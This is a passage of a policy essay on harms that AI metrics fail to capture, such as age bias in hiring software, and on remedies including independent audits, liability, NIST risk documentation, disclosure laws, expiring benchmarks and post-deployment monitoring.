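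Hiring has the same gap. The databases' counting rule would treat Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday and the lawsuit that followed as one incident, however many of the 15,000 people who joined it turn out to have been harmed. Santoro notes that nearly all of America's 500 largest companies use software to manage job applications. Santoro also notes that employers don't have to disclose when AI helps screen candidates, and that the software's sellers don't report how many decisions it affects. A second lawsuit like Mobley's would double the count but be almost no help in estimating an applicant's chance of being unfairly rejected.

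## Proposals for finding and governing what the metrics miss

Outsiders could estimate how often hiring software wrongly rejects people by testing the software or obtaining employers' records. Independent testing has already changed some products, and bans and lawsuits have addressed harms that no company reports figures for. Under newer proposals, developers would list what they don't measure, or regulators would keep reviewing their own tests. There is little or no evidence yet that these newer proposals work.

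### Independent evaluators

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's diesels didn't need the company's permission to test them. Outsiders could also test the face classifiers in the Gender Shades audit, and the classifiers' error rates fell sharply after the results came out. Raman, Shen and colleagues write in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that audits of predictive policing software caused a public outcry, after which some police forces suspended or substantially changed their systems. They say there have been a handful of such successes.

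Outsiders can't simply rent Workday's software to test it, so they would need to be given access to it, and preferably to the applications it has handled. Raman and colleagues want evaluators to have that access, along with a safe harbour (legal protection for people who test a system in good faith). Even then, company staff will often see more than outside evaluators. OpenAI, for example, could study how ChatGPT responds to users of different backgrounds because it held the conversations.

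Access to a model does not reveal the working conditions of the people who labelled its training data, so an evaluator would need payroll records and interviews. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, suggest that regulators may have to rely on complaints from the workers.

A law that requires audits can also make them easy to avoid. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but Raman and colleagues note that it exempted systems with human oversight, which often fails to prevent bias. An employer could avoid the audit by having a manager approve the software's choices.

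Even a good audit of one employer can miss a harm that several employers cause together. Suppose each of five employers uses software that wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants. If the five programs make unrelated mistakes, a qualified person who applies to all five has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being wrongly rejected everywhere. If all five employers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each, the chance is one in five. Every employer's audit would show the same 20% error rate in both cases. An evaluator needs to know which employers share a model to find this problem, so Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose who uses their models and for what.

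### Rules that need no reported metric

A ban suits a harm that is unacceptable in any amount, because legislators don't have to choose a threshold. The EU, for example, bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Bans are less suitable for hiring software or medical chatbots, which can help people as well as hurt them.

A person can sue for discrimination without a published figure, as Derek Mobley's case shows. Numbers usually matter after someone has complained, because lawyers compare how often the software selected older and younger applicants, and a court can order the company to hand over its records.

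Liability gives a firm a reason to reduce a harm that its regulator can't count. In the earlier example, the regulator charged a firm €500,000 for each unit of harm A but couldn't count harm B, which cost the public €3 million a unit. Suppose people hurt by B can sue, and courts award the full €3 million a unit when they win. The firm then does better to work on B first only if more than one sixth of harm B leads to a successful claim, because each unit of B then costs it more than €500,000 on average.

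Chatbot litigation shows the promise and limits of this approach. The suit over Adam Raine's death probably hastened OpenAI's safety plan, but families who never find the conversations are unlikely to sue. When a harm affects a whole country, such as damage to its news supply, the share of it that leads to a payment may be close to zero.

### Recording what nobody measures

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) addresses such gaps. It is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build or use AI. An organisation first identifies its risks and then chooses how to measure them. NIST's *Measure* suggests that the organisation also "document risks or trustworthiness characteristics" it will not measure, justify the decision, and keep a record of metrics it considered but didn't use.

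According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is high or low, but a buyer who finds nothing about a harm in a model card may assume that the harm is unlikely. A written entry could correct this common misreading, and would at least show that the developer had thought about the harm.

Companies have occasionally done something similar, as OpenAI did when it explained why it no longer tracks nuclear risk. California's Adam's Law applies a narrow but binding version of the same idea to chatbot operators that rely only on public benchmarks. No study has yet shown that recording an unmeasured risk makes a company deal with it.

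The developer of a general-purpose language model might write the following entry.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Possible harm | The model ranks older job applicants below equally qualified younger ones. |
| Who might be hurt | Applicants over 40, at any employer that uses the model to sort CVs. Most won't know that it did. |
| Why no measure exists | Employers hold the interview records and don't share them with us. Our stereotype benchmark doesn't involve ranking. We have not built a CV test. |
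| What evidence would count | Interview rates by age from at least three employers; a test on matched CVs; several complaints that describe the same pattern. |
| Who must review it | A specialist in employment discrimination who does not report to the product team and can restrict this use. Next review by 1 June 2027, or within 30 days of a lawsuit. |

The third row contains two different excuses. The developer can't measure interview rates without employers' help, but it could build a CV test before release and has chosen not to. An entry is most useful when it separates the two, because a reviewer can then demand the missing test immediately.

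The test would need care because, as Raman and colleagues warn, changing one personal detail in a text can produce absurd examples. If a tester changes only the graduation year on a CV from 2015 to 1985, the applicant appears to have done nothing for thirty years, and a low ranking might have little to do with age.

NIST also suggests other ways to notice risks that are hard to measure. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists several, including a way for people to challenge faulty outputs, rewards for reporting faults, and regular contact with those who might be affected. Any of these could turn up the complaints that the sample entry needs.

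A company can only list a harm it has already identified, and it may not look very hard. It may also fear that the entry will be used in court to prove it knew about the risk. Its lawyers could then make the entry as vague as the general warnings about AI in many investor filings.

Politics can affect the list too. NIST is revising the framework, and in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies could still record harms in these areas, but the framework would no longer prompt them to.

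There is also no standard place to publish such an entry. In July 2026 NIST released draft templates in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which it intends to propose as the basis for a voluntary standard. The templates cover models and datasets. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many serious risks arise from how the parts of a system interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Hiring software is such a system, with a model, a user interface and an employer's own settings.

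### Why disclosure may change nothing

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps that can make a disclosure law ineffective. Their main example is California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required generative AI developers to publish summaries of their training data.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the disclosures it requires. AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether its data include personal information. That doesn't help a woman find out whether the developer used her medical records, because she would need to search the data. While the legislature was considering the bill, industry objections helped turn "a description" of the data into "a high-level summary". In its resulting statement, which covers all its generative AI services, Google says that some datasets include personal information.

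The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what happens to a company that ignores it. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The state's Attorney General could probably sue under California's unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum fines. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, which is harder than showing that the developer used their work. A developer that discloses fully may give copyright owners the evidence for a much larger claim. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer could rationally choose to break the disclosure law.

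Food labeling rules, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as a model, have been weakly enforced for decades. In 1994, American officials tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Their agencies later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

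Even accurate information can have no effect, a problem called the impact gap. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending. Customers also need an alternative. If every good writing model was trained on copyrighted books, a buyer who objects can't switch to one that wasn't. Companies may also change what they report without changing what they do. After the United States required allergen labels to list sesame, more products listed it because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting sesame that wasn't there than for failing to report sesame that was.

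These objections apply fully to the sample entry if its only readers are job applicants. Few of them will look up a language model's documentation before applying for work, and they can't choose their employer's software anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and others who can analyse them. The Toxics Release Inventory supports that advice, since its figures probably had most of their effect through state officials who could write rules. The reviewer in the last row of the entry also matters because they can restrict the use even if nobody outside the company reads the entry.

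### Reviewing the measures themselves

In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco assume that every AI metric will eventually stop working as developers and models adapt to it. They make a three-part proposal for how oversight bodies should plan for this.

Reviewers would examine the metrics as well as the results. For example, on a platform that rewards user engagement, engineers, outside researchers and affected users would meet regularly to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure, whether or not engagement had risen. This part of the proposal is the most likely to find what the metrics miss, because participants can raise harms that nobody has measured.

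Gasser and his co-authors say that American regulation of medical devices already works somewhat like this. A company whose device contains AI can give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for future changes, including how it will test each one. But the plan mainly covers changes to the device, and a company could follow it without anyone asking whether the tests still track harm to patients. This example is therefore weak evidence for the wider proposal.

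They would also replace single scores with several measures that limit one another. Suppose a new version of a hiring tool raises the share of recommended applicants who turn out to be good employees from 70% to 80%. It also lowers the interview rate for older applicants from 82% of the younger applicants' rate to 54%. A combined score that gives the first measure four fifths of the weight rises from 72 to 75. If each measure has its own minimum, and the minimum for the interview ratio is 80%, the new version fails.

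Separate minimums protect only what somebody has decided to measure. Expanding the toxic chemicals list in 1995 revealed more pollution, but not from chemicals that remained unlisted. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, each new measured task can also draw effort away from unmeasured tasks.

A final proposal is to treat a failing metric as information and give every major evaluation framework an expiry date. A benchmark would then become invalid unless someone showed that it still measured what it was supposed to. Signs that a benchmark is failing include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, leading models that all score about the same, and scores that improve while results in real use do not. An expiry date might have retired Europe's laboratory test for diesel cars sooner.

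Expiry dates carry a risk that the essay doesn't discuss. If a company's duty to test ends when the benchmark expires, opponents can end the duty by delaying the replacement benchmark. An administration that wanted to stop counting greenhouse gases could have let a rule with an expiry date lapse without proposing a repeal. It is safer to let the benchmark expire but keep the duty to test, so that a company without a valid benchmark has to justify another method.

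The proposal is untested. Gasser and his co-authors acknowledge that existing institutions can't yet work this way, and they leave the question of which body should do it to later research.

### Monitoring after release

Many of these harms appear only once people are using a system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), divides monitoring into six categories, based on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 that included about 200 outside experts. The examples in the table apply these categories to the kinds of harm described earlier.

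| Category | What it checks | Example of a harm it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A fraud detector begins to flag more innocent families |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available and consistent | A hospital loses a tool that its staff depend on |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | An adult comes to rely on a chatbot for emotional support |
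| Security | Whether people can attack or misuse it | Hackers take over accounts through a support assistant |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and policies | A customer adapts an image model to make sexual deepfakes |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | A change in search results starves news sites of readers |

A company that monitors only the first two categories can see from the list that it has no data on the others. But Rao and colleagues aimed to catalogue the difficulties of monitoring, and they didn't test whether monitoring reduces harm.

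The difficulties are greatest where existing metrics are weakest, as with human factors and large-scale impacts. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Companies could ask users about their experience, but one participant expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users to answer. Incident logs may completely miss large-scale impacts, because a harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one person's case.

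Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to find. A company with excellent server logs but no contact with its users' families could monitor constantly and learn a lot about response times, but little about harms that families would notice. More detailed conversation logs would help but would intrude further on users' privacy. Developers of models that anyone can download may have no logs at all.

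Monitoring also costs money, and one participant said that companies have no incentive to build it unless customers will pay for it. Customers have little reason to pay for finding harms to other people, which is an argument for making monitoring a legal duty, as the EU plans to do for high-risk systems.

### Cost, attention and privacy

Every proposal that adds a test or a report costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. Raman and colleagues warn that badly designed fairness rules could strengthen the biggest developers, who can most easily afford to comply. Shen and colleagues note that checking whether companies have filed their disclosures can divert officials from pursuing more harmful practices.

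Exempting small companies or small models would reduce the burden, but it would also exempt simple formulas that can discriminate in lending or hiring. Raman and colleagues would instead decide which systems to cover by asking how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how widely it is used and who bears the harm. An algorithm that ranks patients for organ transplants may need very little computing power, but patients can't opt out and a mistake can be fatal. The algorithm would therefore get close scrutiny, while a large model that suggests recipes might get very little.

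They would not ask developers to disclose their training data or fine-tuning methods, partly because nobody yet knows how to work out from these whether a finished product will treat people fairly. Leaving out these disclosures answers part of the objection about cost. But their approach relies on officials' judgement, and a company can calculate its training compute more easily than it can predict how severe an agency will judge a harm to be.

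Collecting demographic data can endanger some groups. To check whether a chatbot serves non-citizens or gay people worse than others, a company has to find out which users belong to those groups, and that list could expose them to surveillance. Raman and colleagues suggest collecting as little of this data as possible and keeping it separate from other records. Where even that is unsafe, a rule that prohibits the harmful conduct may protect people better than a metric that requires them to disclose their group membership.
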